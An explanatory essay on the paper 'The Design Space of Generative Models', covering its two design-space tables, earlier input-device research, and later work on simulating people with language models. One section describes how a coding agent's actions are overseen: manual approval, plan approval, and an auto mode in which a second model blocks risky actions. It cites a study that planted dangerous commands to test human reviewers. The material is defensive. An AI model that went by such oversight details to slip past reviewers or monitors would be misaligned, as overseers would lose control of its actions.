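# "The Design Space of Generative Models" and Meredith Ringel Morris's views on interaction with advanced AI

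## What is a design space, and why did the authors want one for generative models?

*The Design Space of Generative Models* (2023), by Morris, Cai and colleagues, is a short position paper on how people interact with generative AI models. These models learn from large data sets to produce new text, images or other media. Researchers also call a generative model that serves many purposes a foundation model. The paper is in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers. It proposes two design spaces and reports no experiment. A design space is a set of questions a designer has to settle, called dimensions, each with its possible answers. One dimension, for example, is the format in which a user gives input. Designers can use the space to classify existing designs and look for untried ones.

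Meredith Ringel Morris, the first author, is an HCI researcher who came to AI through accessibility work. According to her Google Research profile, she founded the Ability research group at Microsoft Research and later led the People + AI Research team at Google Research. She is now Director for Human-AI Interaction Research at Google DeepMind and has since written about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. Her co-authors are Carrie J. Cai, Jess Holbrook, Chinmay Kulkarni and Michael Terry. All five were at Google Research when they did the work, but Holbrook had moved to Meta by the time they posted the paper.

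### The model: input devices in 1990

"The Design Space of Generative Models" takes the idea of a design space, and most of its title, from *The Design Space of Input Devices* (1990), by Stuart Card, Jock Mackinlay and George Robertson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. They faced a market crowded with keyboards, mice, pen tablets, dial boxes, gloves and body suits, which other researchers had already tried to sort. James Foley, Victor Wallace and Peggy Chan grouped devices by the graphics tasks each could perform. Card and colleagues found this reasonable but somewhat ad hoc, with no way of telling whether the list was complete. William Buxton and Ronald Baecker grouped devices by the physical property each one senses, but covered only continuous devices, which left out on-off buttons. Card and colleagues wanted a description from which one could derive devices, including ones nobody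 had built.

They start by defining an input device as something that turns a physical action into a value a program can use. A full description of a device has six parts: the physical property it senses, the range of inputs it accepts, its current state, the rule that turns input into output, the range of outputs, and a catch-all for anything else about how it works. A radio's volume knob, for example, senses rotation around the axis that sticks out of the panel, accepts anything from 0 to 270 degrees, and outputs the same number. The knob that selects the waveband turns through 90 degrees, but its rule maps every position to 0, 45 or 90.

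The primitives of the scheme are the physical properties a device can sense. There are eight.

| | Linear | Rotary |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | position | rotation |
| Relative position | movement | change of rotation |
| Absolute force | force | torque |
| Relative force | change of force | change of torque |

Each property can apply along or around any of three axes, which gives a chart of 24 cells. A device's position within its cell shows how many different values it can register, from a couple for a button to practically any number for a smooth dial.

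Three operators combine primitives into devices. *Merge* joins two sensors so that the result accepts any combination of their values. *Layout* puts separate sensors on one panel or in one case. *Connect* feeds the output of one device into the input of another.

A mouse is easy to describe this way. One sensor registers movement left and right, and another registers movement forward and back. Merging them gives movement over a plane. Each of the three buttons senses vertical position and has only two states. Layout puts the buttons in the same case as the movement sensor. Connect links the mouse to the on-screen cursor, which also counts as a device, although it exists only in software.

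Once a designer has described the mouse this way, they can change any entry to describe a different device. If the first two sensors measure force instead of movement, the description fits a stick that stays still and registers how hard the user pushes it. That device already existed, and Card had helped test one against the mouse in 1978. Other substitutions correspond to empty cells in the chart, and each of those is a candidate for a new device. Card and colleagues admitted that many of the candidates would be bad, but they did use the scheme to help design new controls for moving around in virtual three-dimensional environments.

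So the chart needs a companion, some way of telling the promising empty cells from the hopeless ones. Card and colleagues proposed two criteria. A device is *expressive* if the user can convey exactly the intended meaning with it and nothing else; a touch panel that can only tell points a quarter of an inch apart fails when the user wants one particular pixel. It is *effective* if the user can do so well, in terms of speed, errors, cost or desk space. For speed they relied on Fitts's law, an established regularity in how long people take to point at things. The difficulty of a pointing task, in bits, is

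ID = log₂(D/S + 0.5),

where D is the distance to the target and S is its size. Leaving aside a constant for starting and finishing the movement, the time needed is ID divided by the bandwidth of the device in bits per second. That bandwidth depends heavily on which muscles drive the device.

*A Morphological Analysis of the Design Space of Input Devices* (1991), a follow-up by the same three researchers, estimates how quickly people could point to a word on a screen in different ways. A word 2.3 cm wide and 9.7 cm away has a difficulty of 2.24 bits. With a mouse, at about 10 bits per second, pointing to it takes roughly 220 milliseconds. A headmouse, which moves the cursor when the user moves their head, takes 540 milliseconds because the neck muscles manage only about 4 bits per second. Fingers might manage 40 bits per second, which would cut the time to 56 milliseconds. The finger figure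 comes from people inserting pegs under a microscope, so it is closer to an upper limit for the hand than a prediction for any product, and Card and colleagues did not know whether anyone could build a device that reached it. Still, the calculation pointed to a part of the design space worth exploring, and one of the researchers used it in designing new devices.

It also ruled out the headmouse for editing text, because the device was precise enough for looking around a virtual room but too coarse for text. A colleague at the lab did not believe this and blamed lack of practice, so he set out to edit text with a headmouse for eight hours. The device was still too coarse, and he could not move his neck for three days afterward.

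Morris and colleagues kept only part of this approach. They credit the 1990 paper with showing that design spaces are useful for "analysis and invention", and they want to use their own to describe existing interfaces and notice ones that don't exist yet. Their design spaces are tables in which each row lists the choices for one dimension. The tables have no operators for building complex designs out of simple ones, and no counterpart to Fitts's law. A designer can use such a table to find an untried combination, but not to learn whether it is any good.

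Card and colleagues' older scheme could not simply have been extended to generative models. Voice was the only device in the earlier taxonomies that they failed to place on their chart. The chart covers positions and forces, so it has no cell for language, which is what people mostly give to a generative model.

### Generative models in 2022

When the authors were writing, people typically used a model by typing a prompt, the text or other input that tells the model what to do. The authors cite four models as examples of the state of the art. OpenAI's GPT-3 writes text. OpenAI (2020) had opened access to it through what the company called a "text in, text out" interface, in which the user supplies any text and the model continues it. A few worked examples in the prompt are enough to "program" the model for a new task. LaMDA was Google's model for conversation. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's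 Imagen turn a written description into a picture.

Public access to these models varied considerably. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E by September 2022 and making over two million images a day. Nobody outside Google could try Imagen, because Google Research had decided not to release its code or a public demo.

People usually used generative models through an open text box, but there were exceptions. DALL-E users could also ask for variations on an existing image or edit part of one (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). Google offered LaMDA through an app with three narrow demonstrations (Google, 2022). In one, the user names a place and explores it in imagination. In another, the model breaks a goal into subtasks, and the third is a conversation only about dogs. Morris and colleagues were therefore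 describing a tendency when they wrote that interfaces of the time gave users little or no feedback on their input and returned mostly static output.

"The Design Space of Generative Models" says the interface matters even when the underlying model is the same, because it can affect who is able to use the model, how safe it is, and what people use it for. The paper gives these three reasons in a single sentence and offers no evidence for them, but some can be found in the record of the period.

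"The Design Space of Generative Models" contrasts machine-learning engineers with general users when it discusses who can use a model. ChatGPT is the obvious example of an interface opening a model to general users. OpenAI (2022) built it from a model that had finished training early that year, gave it a conversational format, and made it free to try on a web page, hoping that an "accessible interface" would bring in useful feedback. But ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of the interface, because OpenAI had also trained the model further on human feedback to make it better at dialogue.

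The case for safety is stronger, because companies were already making decisions on that basis. Morris and colleagues have in mind interfaces that help users spot or question bad outputs. Google's LaMDA app asked people to rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. When OpenAI reviewed applications built on GPT-3, it asked how open-ended each one was, because it considered applications that let anyone generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts "especially susceptible to misuse". It considered an application safer if it limited topic or length, or had a human check the output. By that reasoning, choosing an open text box affects safety even if the designer doesn't consider it a safety decision.

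The third reason is that an interface that saves users effort could make more uses of a model worthwhile. Prompt engineering, the trial and error by which users find wording that gets the result they want, could be tedious. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT might reply that it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased. An interview study from October 2022, *Large-scale Text-to-Image Generation Models for Visual Artists' Creative Works*, is consistent with this reasoning. It found that artists had trouble bringing such models into their work, and it recommended, among other things, input beyond text and help with writing prompts. Interviews can identify such difficulties, but they can't show whether the proposed changes would resolve them.

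Others saw the same gap. *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (January 2023) starts from the need for guidance on designing these applications for productive and safe use.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more optimistic about the text box. When ChatGPT came out, he wrote that until people have neural interfaces, "language interfaces are probably the next best thing" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*). He was impressed that one interface could serve so many different tasks. Morris and colleagues treat typed language as one choice among several, and they suggest that a sketch or a musical score might sometimes be a better input for generating an image. Their paper does not settle the disagreement.

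### From workshop poster to preprint

The authors wrote the paper for an online workshop on human-centered AI, held on 9 December 2022 as part of NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. The call for papers asked for position papers of one or two pages, with a deadline of 22 September in the version that ISPR circulated (2022). The NeurIPS programme (2022) lists the paper among the posters under a slightly different title, "The Design Space of Pre-Trained Models". NeurIPS does not publish workshop papers, and the authors posted theirs on the preprint server arXiv in April 2023.

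The abstract on Google Research's website (2022) has the paper's current title, but it uses "pre-trained, general AI models" where the arXiv version has "pre-trained, generative AI models", and it uses "pre-trained models" in the lines that follow. The older term is broader because "pre-trained" describes how developers make a model, including one that only sorts or labels data, while "generative" describes what a model can do. The authors do not explain the change, and the proposal is the same in both abstracts.

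OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about ten weeks after the submission deadline and nine days before the workshop. The text that the authors posted the following April does not mention it. When they write about "today's" interfaces, they mean those that existed before hundreds of companies added chat windows to their products.

Morris and her coauthors call both design spaces "preliminary", not definitive or complete, and offer them for discussion at the workshop. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Morris (2023) adds a broader motive. She writes that AI and HCI have much to learn from each other, but that researchers in the two fields still do not talk to each other enough.

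There are two design spaces because HCI can be applied to generative models and the models can be applied to HCI. The first lays out the choices in designing an interface through which people give a model input and receive its output. The second treats a model as a prototyping material that designers can use to build and try out early versions of other systems.

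## How does the paper map what people put into a model and what they get back?

The first design space is a table of eleven dimensions, four for input and seven for output. Morris and colleagues filled it with features that products already had in 2022 and others that they imagined.

| Side | Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Media | language, image, video, audio, multimodal |
| Input | Format | free-form, restricted choice, templated, edits |
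| Input | Explainability | input tokenization, input frequency, blocklists |
| Input | Evolution | prompting, prompt-tuning, fine-tuning, retraining |
| Output | Media | language, image, video, audio, multimodal |
| Output | Product | artifact, customized model, prompt(s) |
| Output | Timing | asynchronous, real-time |
| Output | Operation | classification, completion, creation, information extraction, transformation |
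| Output | Interactions | quality control, input iteration, query |
| Output | Explainability | link to input, link to training data, metadata embedding, transparency |
| Output | Format | detail, quantity, stylistic choices, standardization |

Media has two rows because input and output can differ, as when DALL-E turns a sentence into a picture.

The input format row starts with free-form input, such as an open text box. Restricted choice means picking from a menu, as customers do with many service chatbots. A template lays out the parts of a complicated prompt so that a beginner can see what to fill in. With edits, the user starts from something that already exists, for instance by circling the part of a generated picture that came out wrong.

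Input explainability means telling users how the system handles what they typed. Language models break text into pieces called tokens, and an interface could show where the breaks fall. It could also show when a word is on a blocklist, so users wouldn't have to guess why a prompt failed. "The Design Space of Generative Models" doesn't define "input frequency", but the term may refer to how common a word or phrase is in the training data. Morris and her coauthors hope such feedback would improve users' mental models of how the system works.

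Evolution covers the ways input can change the model itself. "The Design Space of Generative Models" lists four without explaining them, roughly from lightest to heaviest. Prompting steers the model without changing it. Prompt-tuning also leaves the model unchanged, but trains a short sequence of numbers that the system puts before each input. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples, and retraining repeats the training.

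The product row on the output side covers users who want something other than the text or picture. Someone who spends an afternoon finding a prompt that reliably produces good product descriptions may value the prompt more than any one description. Timing depends partly on technical limits, since a model that generates video may be too slow to respond in real time. But "The Design Space of Generative Models" also presents slow output as an opportunity, because users could preview a partial result and give feedback on it.

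The five operations are easiest to grasp from the authors' examples:

- classification: deciding whether a word names a type of food
- completion: supplying the punchline to a joke
- creation: writing a short story
- information extraction: answering questions from the training data
- transformation: turning English into French

They expected that people would discover more operations as models improved.

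Interactions are what a user can do with an output, such as reporting a safety problem, editing the output and feeding it back in, or asking why the model produced a particular part. "The Design Space of Generative Models" acknowledges that asking why is also a form of explainability, so one feature can belong in two rows. Metadata embedding, another explainability feature, stores details such as the prompt and the model version inside the generated file. Transparency means telling users when a safety filter or some other constraint has affected what they see.

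The last row, output format, covers how much detail to show, such as warnings or confidence values, and whether to give one answer or several. A user who only sees one answer may assume the model could not have given another. The row also covers standardization, which means producing output in a form that other models or tools can take as input.

### PromptMaker, the authors' own example

Morris and colleagues try the table out on PromptMaker, a Google tool that lets people who are not machine-learning experts build and test a feature by writing a prompt. Jiang, Olson and colleagues (2022) describe the tool in *PromptMaker* and report on eleven Google practitioners who had built prototypes by prompting. Their description includes several things that the tool's placement in the table leaves out.

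| Dimension | Placement by Morris and colleagues | Also described by Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input media | language | – |
| Input format | free-form | structured mode, with a row for each set of examples |
| Input explainability | none | – |
| Evolution | none, "of the prompts" | – |
| Output media | language | – |
| Product | the text itself | prompts that users share in a gallery or export to web applications |
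| Timing | real-time | – |
| Operation | classification, completion, creation, information extraction | transformation (translation) |
| Interactions | safety reporting | – |
| Output explainability | not discussed separately | – |
| Output format | safety warnings | several alternative outputs |

These omissions are odd because Carrie Cai and Michael Terry worked on both papers. The structured mode looks like templated input. English-to-French translation is the running example in the PromptMaker paper and the later paper's example of transformation, yet transformation is missing from PromptMaker's list of operations. PromptMaker also has a slider for "temperature", which sets how random the output is, and the table has no obvious cell for a slider. Morris and colleagues may have had a different version in mind, since they mention safety warnings and safety reporting and Jiang and colleagues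 do not. Even so, two designers could easily classify the same product differently.

The example is meant to show how the table exposes gaps. "The Design Space of Generative Models" points out that PromptMaker offers neither explainability nor evolution of prompts, and calls this an oversight that its creators might now notice. Two of the paper's authors helped create PromptMaker, so the remark is probably a joke at their own expense.

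Jiang and colleagues had found in interviews that people could not tell which part of a prompt had caused a change in the output, especially since the same prompt could give different results on different runs. Experienced users struggled to track whether a prompt was getting better, and wanted quality scores and standard sets of test inputs. A designer could have found this gap from the table alone, but only the interviews showed that users wanted it filled.

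The meaning of "evolution" is less clear. In the table, it refers to changes in the model, and prompting is one of the four choices. PromptMaker is a tool for prompting, and the authors say it explicitly supports prompts with and without worked examples, so by the table's definition it belongs in the first cell of the evolution row. When they say it offers no evolution, they seem to mean that it doesn't help people improve a prompt over time. Both are reasonable things to ask about an interface, but they need separate rows. Morris repeated the example in her 2023 summary without clearing this up.

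### Why few choices are good or bad in themselves

"The Design Space of Generative Models" uses two examples to warn against reading the table as a checklist on which a product with more explainability features scores higher.

The first is anthropomorphization, or giving a system human-like traits, which is common in chatbots. "The Design Space of Generative Models" describes many risks in doing this inappropriately or without telling users they are dealing with AI, but suggests it may still suit some customer service or entertainment products.

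The paper's second example is an image generator that stores the prompt in each picture as metadata. Professional artists may consider their prompts intellectual property and not want to share them with every file. In a clip art generator for documents and slides, the same feature could help blind readers, because screen-reading software could read the prompt aloud as a description of the picture.

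The clip-art case is slightly oversimplified, because a prompt describes what the user asked for, which may not be what the model drew. In *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Justin Weisz and three colleagues at IBM give the example that a request for a bunny with a carrot may produce a picture with no carrot. A blind reader would then hear about a carrot that isn't there. The metadata would still be better than nothing in many documents, but someone would have to check it.

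"The Design Space of Generative Models" correctly argues that the right choice depends on who will use the product and for what. Neither is a dimension of the table, so a designer has to get that information elsewhere.

### An AI agent of 2026 in the table

The table predates the AI agents that now carry out long tasks for users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good test of the table. Morris and colleagues did not place it there, and the placement here relies on Anthropic's documentation. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the user describes a task and the system gathers information, acts and checks the results, sometimes over dozens of steps. It can read and edit files, run commands and search the web.

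Much of the paper's table, which was written before ChatGPT came out, fits Claude Code well. The user mostly types free-form language, but also picks from menus when the system needs approval, and can edit a plan before the agent carries it out. One command shows what is taking up space in the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can consider at once, which is close to the paper's idea of input explainability. The output is text and code, delivered in real time or, if the user leaves a long task running, asynchronously. A user can also type a correction while the agent is working, and it will adjust before its next step, much like the feedback on partial outputs that the paper describes for slow models. Metadata embedding has a counterpart too, because Claude Code can add a line to a saved code change crediting itself as co-author.

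The map handles actions less well, because all five operations produce some kind of content, and deleting a file or updating a live website does not. "The Design Space of Generative Models" predicts new operations, so one could add "action" to the row. But a designer would still need to ask whether the user can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that this does not work for changes to remote systems such as databases.

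Memory is also hard to place in the table. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code begins each session by loading instructions written by the user and notes the agent wrote in earlier sessions. Technically this is prompting, but the table does not distinguish a prompt used once from one that affects every later session, or a prompt written by the user from one written by the model. "The Design Space of Generative Models" does consider long-term context, but puts it in its other design space, the one for prototyping.

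The table also has no dimension for initiative. Its timing row covers only when output arrives after a person has asked for it. Anthropic's *Overview* lists tasks that Claude Code can run on a schedule, such as reviewing code changes every morning. A task can also start when another program sends a request or someone proposes a change to a shared code base, according to Anthropic's *Web scheduled tasks*.

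Permissions are probably the most important omission. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes what the agent may do without approval. In manual mode, the agent needs approval for most edits, commands and network access. In plan mode, it normally needs approval for a plan before editing anything. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look risky. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended this to all plans.

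Anthropic published its reasons in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users were approving 97% of individual permission requests, which suggested that many had stopped reading them, although they rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests.

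Anthropic was defending a decision about its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. People may also reject a plan because they want a different one. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and it comes from changing who reviews an action, not which model proposes it. This supports Morris and colleagues' claim that the interface affects safety, but their table leaves out who reviews an action, so a manual session and an auto session would get almost the same entries in all eleven rows.

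Researchers who study agents have arrived at dimensions of this kind. For *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025) drew up categories from a review of eleven agents that operate ordinary software for the user. They revised the categories after interviewing eight practitioners, then checked them with twenty users, who gave tasks to an "agent" secretly played by a researcher. Two of the four main categories, user queries and explainability, overlap with the 2022 table, but a third, user control, has no row there. The categories in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) include memory, tool use, the effects of actions and access to files and accounts. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, participants trusted the agent most when it gave analysis or recommendations and least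 when it carried out external actions. The paper suggests letting users set different rules for different actions, so that an agent might always ask before sending an email but search files without asking.

A month after the workshop, *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* advised designers to ask whether a system acts proactively or just responds, and whether it changes the user's work directly or only makes recommendations. The question of how much a machine should do by itself was already decades old, and the IBM team cited a 1978 report on it.

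### Other ways to make such a map

Morris and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their eleven dimensions. They mention a handful of systems as examples but do not survey existing interfaces. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (September 2026) shows what a survey can add. The team started with 21 systems they knew, found 33 more through four recent reviews, and removed three that did not meet their criteria, leaving 51 research systems and practitioner tools.

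They describe each system in three parts: the controls the user sees, the part of the model that those controls change, and the mapping between the two. Two systems in the collection, GANSlider and SliderSpace, show why the distinction matters. Both give the user sliders to change an image, and both follow a rule of the form

w₁ = w₀ + sΔw,

where s is how far the user moves the slider and Δw is a fixed direction of change. But in GANSlider, w is a set of numbers that describes the style of one image, while in SliderSpace it is the weights of the model. In the 2022 table, the two would look alike.

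The formula also reveals a weakness that the two systems share. Equal movements of the slider produce equal changes in w, but people may see hardly any difference in one part of the range and a sudden jump in another. The 2026 design space proposes a mapping that would make equal movements produce changes that look equally large to the user. This specific idea for a new interface comes from examining a mapping that Morris and colleagues' table does not include. Card, Mackinlay and Robertson's scheme did cover such mappings, in the rule that turns a device's input into output.

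The 2026 paper does not cite Morris and colleagues among its 18 references. Its authors may have read the earlier paper, but they did not present their work as a refinement of it.

The survey has drawbacks too. It covers only image models, and it left out tools with trivial controls and tools for open-ended browsing. It also starts from what people have already built, whereas Morris and colleagues could list a musical score as a possible input for an image model without finding anyone who had tried it. Liang and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding features they had imagined to those they found in existing agents.

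The IBM team instead offered seven principles that are closer to advice than to a list of options. They advise designers to plan for multiple outputs, imperfect results, exploration and human control, help users form accurate mental models, provide explanations, and guard against harm. For example, Morris and colleagues list showing one output or several as choices, while in the IBM principles the answer depends on the user's task. Someone who needs a single finished result may want help filtering and comparing the candidates, while someone looking for ideas may want to collect, annotate and vary them.

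The IBM authors admitted that they still had to test their seven principles in practice. They later got feedback from practitioners, compared the principles with real products and had two design teams use them, then reduced the seven to six in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 version cites Morris and colleagues only in passing, in a sentence about letting users explore possibilities.

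Without rules for combining choices, the 2022 table is also hard to search for untried designs, because an empty cell means different things in different rows. Taking exactly one choice from each row would give 1,728,000 designs, but the entries in most rows aren't alternatives. Real-time and asynchronous output are, at least for a given result, but a product could have all of the explainability features. The four entries under output format are separate questions about detail, quantity, style and standardization, each with its own answers.

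Morris and colleagues called the table preliminary and hoped that further research would refine it. That is fair for a short workshop paper, and it accounts for the missing dimensions, since anyone can add a row for permissions or initiative. But the output format row would need to be split up, and evolution would need a definition that fits the paper's own example.

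## How does the paper map the use of models for designing and testing software?

For the second design space, which covers generative models as a prototyping material, Morris and colleagues propose six dimensions with three choices each.

| Dimension | Choices |
|---|---|
| Goal | field, studio, lab |
| Role of AI | as-is capabilities, stand-in for a future model, synthetic data |
| Context | context-free, minimal, deep |
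| Lifecycle | inspiration, building, evaluation |
| Fidelity | proving, scaling, serving |
| Media | text, images and video, sound |

The goal is what the designer hopes to achieve with the prototype. Its three options use terms from the design researchers John Zimmerman and Jodi Forlizzi. A "field" prototype shows how a system might behave in the setting where people would use it. In a "studio" prototype, users and the model make something together. A "lab" prototype isolates one phenomenon for study.

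Designers can use a model for tasks it already does well. They can also use it in place of a specialized model that doesn't exist yet, to find out whether that model would be worth building. Third, they can use it to generate synthetic data, such as invented user actions or posts.

Context is the amount of background information the model works with. Rewriting a sentence to be more polite requires none, and recommending a movie based on a short list of favorites requires a little. Matching an author's rhetorical preferences might require months of their writing.

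The lifecycle row covers the stages of a project. A model can suggest scenarios at the start, stand in for an unfinished component during development, or simulate users for an evaluation. Fidelity depends on how robust, fast and safe the prototype has to be. A rough prototype may be enough to prove or disprove a design idea. Scaling means reaching more people than designers could with "Wizard of Oz" testing, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Serving means putting the model into a finished product.

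Choosing one option from each row gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Morris and colleagues don't give this count. Options can overlap here, as in the first table. For example, a prototype can help with both inspiration and evaluation.

### Studio and lab: Wordcraft and AI Chains

The studio example is Wordcraft, a text editor for writing stories with AI, which Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team ran on LaMDA. In *Wordcraft*, Yuan, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2022) asked people to write short stories with and without the tool. Writers could discuss the story with the model, get suggestions when stuck, or make requests in their own words, such as making a passage "more Dickensian". In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) then commissioned stories from 13 published writers, because most earlier studies of such tools had relied on amateurs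 in contrived settings. Morris and colleagues point out that Wordcraft needs real users to serve its purpose as a prototype.

The lab example is AI Chains, which Tongshuang Wu wrote with Terry and Cai, two co-authors of the design-space paper. The team studied whether people can control a language model better, and see more clearly what it is doing, when they break its work into smaller steps and combine the results.

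Social Simulacra, the field example, also uses a chain of prompts, so a technique that one team studies in the lab can become part of another team's field prototype.

### Field: filling a forum before it opens

Someone planning an online community can usually recruit only a few testers, and a small, friendly group may never produce the trolling and off-topic posts that come with a crowd. *Social Simulacra* (2022) addresses this problem with SimReddit, a tool that uses GPT-3 to fill a planned Reddit forum with made-up users and conversations. Joon Sung Park of Stanford led the work, and Morris and Cai were co-authors.

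The designer describes the community's goal, its rules and the personas of about ten sample members, such as a struggling musician who is also a troll. GPT-3 expands these to a thousand personas. For each post, the software writes a prompt containing one persona, the goal and the rules. The prompt ends with an opening HTML tag, so GPT-3 writes the post inside the tag and then closes it. The software then flips a weighted coin to decide whether the thread gets another reply. The designer can also add a troll or a moderator to a conversation, or generate several possible continuations.

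Park and colleagues first tested whether the conversations looked real. They chose 50 Reddit forums that had opened after GPT-3's release, so that the model could not have seen them in training, and recreated each from its stated goal and rules. Judges saw a real and a fake conversation side by side and tried to pick the real one. The 200 judges were divided equally among four sources of fakes, and each made 100 comparisons. They chose wrongly 41% of the time when the fakes came from SimReddit's full method, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 32% when paid crowdworkers had written the fakes. When SimReddit worked without the community's goal and rules, the error rate fell from 41% to 21%.

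This is good evidence that the conversations were plausible, though the judges still did better than chance. We can't infer much from it about whether a real community would run into the problems that appear in its simulation. Park and colleagues wanted to show designers a range of possibilities, and never promised that real communities would match them. But they had 50 real forums, and could have checked how many of the problems in those forums also appeared in the simulations.

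Their second study involved 16 people who had designed or moderated online communities. Each drafted a design for a new forum, read simulated conversations and could then revise the draft. Fifteen made changes, mostly to prevent problems they had seen in the simulation. One participant, who wanted a forum on international affairs, read a generated post about Russian troops in Ukraine and realized that moderators would have to watch for troll farms. Another had expected a plain list of events in Pittsburgh and was pleased to see simulated users looking for friends to go with. Several participants said they normally wrote rules only after something had gone wrong.

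All 16 designers thought the tool added something to their design process. But the study had no comparison group, so a simple checklist of common problems might have prompted many of the same changes. Park and colleagues suspected that simulated conversations would jog designers' memories better than a checklist, but they did not test this.

Morris and colleagues use Social Simulacra as the worked example for their second table. They classify its goal as the field, the model's role as supplying synthetic data, the lifecycle stage as evaluation and the medium as text. By their definitions, its context is minimal, because GPT-3 gets only a persona, a description of the community and the thread so far. Its fidelity is scaling, because it shows the designer far more users than anyone could recruit for a test. Evaluation doesn't quite fit, since the designers used SimReddit before their forums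 existed and the Pittsburgh participant got a new idea from it, which sounds more like inspiration.

The table also has no row for how closely simulated people match real ones. The three choices under Fidelity, despite the name, describe what a prototype is for. This gap became more important as the same researchers went on to simulate people in more detail.

### From believable characters to real individuals

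Park, Cai and Morris continued with *Generative Agents* (2023), written with three colleagues at Stanford. They put 25 characters in Smallville, a simulated town that resembles the video game The Sims. The software keeps a written record of everything each character experiences, whereas SimReddit's personas had no memory beyond the current thread. For each new prompt, it selects entries by how recent, important and relevant they are. From time to time the model draws broader conclusions from these entries. It also writes each character a plan for the day. Without one, a character might eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and one o'clock. In the 2022 table's terms, the researchers had moved from minimal to deep context.

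One hundred people ranked interview answers written in character by how believable they were. The full system came first, with a rating of 29.9 on a scale that works much like chess ratings. Removing the broader conclusions lowered the rating to 26.9, and removing the plans as well lowered it to 25.6. Crowdworkers who answered in character got 23.0, and the model with no memory got 21.2.

The researchers also let the town run for two simulated days. One character started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 characters knew about it, and five of the twelve guests came. The characters also made mistakes. Some walked into an occupied bathroom, and one described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The characters were also so agreeable that the party's host rarely turned down a suggestion, even if it didn't suit her.

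Believability is a reasonable standard for a game, but researchers who want to learn about people need accuracy. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), again including Cai and Morris, set out to measure that accuracy in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their lives and opinions. To simulate one of them, the software puts the whole transcript into a prompt and instructs a language model to imitate that person.

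The participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Participants answered again two weeks later, because people do not always give the same answer twice. The main measure takes this into account:

normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy ÷ person's own consistency = 68.85% ÷ 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The simulations got almost a third of the answers wrong, so the headline figure of 85% is not the share they got right. The participants themselves changed nearly a fifth of their answers, and random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached a normalized accuracy of 0.71.

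The participants and the simulations also took part in five social science experiments. The same four original findings held up with both, but the simulations were much worse at showing how strong the effects were. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of effect sizes, yet the simulated effects were larger in every experiment, from a third larger to nine times as large. The high correlation also depends on one experiment that had a far bigger effect than the rest, and without it the correlation works out at about 0.75.

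*Generative Agents* and the 2024 paper continue the work that began with *Social Simulacra*. Both cite it, and a 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, describes *Generative Agents* as based on its techniques. Neither *Generative Agents* nor the 2024 paper cites "The Design Space of Generative Models". Morris and Cai knew its table, but nothing in the later papers suggests that it guided the work.

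### How accurate are simulated participants now?

In April 2026, Park and his co-authors revised the 2024 paper and renamed it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. The revised version gives these normalized accuracies for survey questions that the simulations had not seen:

| Information about the person | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 74% |
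| Surveys | 82% |
| Interview | 83% |
| Interview and surveys | 86% |

In 2024 the researchers concluded that interviews were more effective than surveys for this purpose. In the revision, the advantage of interviews is one percentage point. Adding more information about a person also seems to bring smaller and smaller gains.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), by contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would rather have. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This result is useful for estimating average preferences, but a model can do better than a person on this test without representing minority preferences. If 70% of people prefer the first life, two people picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that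 always picks the first life will agree with 70% of people.

### The case against replacing participants

Such a model illustrates one part of the main objection to simulated participants. That part is stated in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. The other part concerns power. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue for both in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*. Five of its eight authors worked at Google Research or Google DeepMind, so this was partly a disagreement among colleagues.

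Agnew and colleagues reviewed 13 papers and three commercial products that explored replacing human participants with AI. Speed was the most common motive, followed by lower costs and more diverse data, and some proposals also aimed to protect participants from harm. The review included Social Simulacra, which it described as "mixed" on substitution, but left out Generative Agents because Agnew and colleagues considered it a study of how agents behave with one another.

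Some of their objections are practical. Models make things up, and their information about public opinion dates from their training. They are also worse at reproducing the views of some groups, including older and religious people. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might solve these problems.

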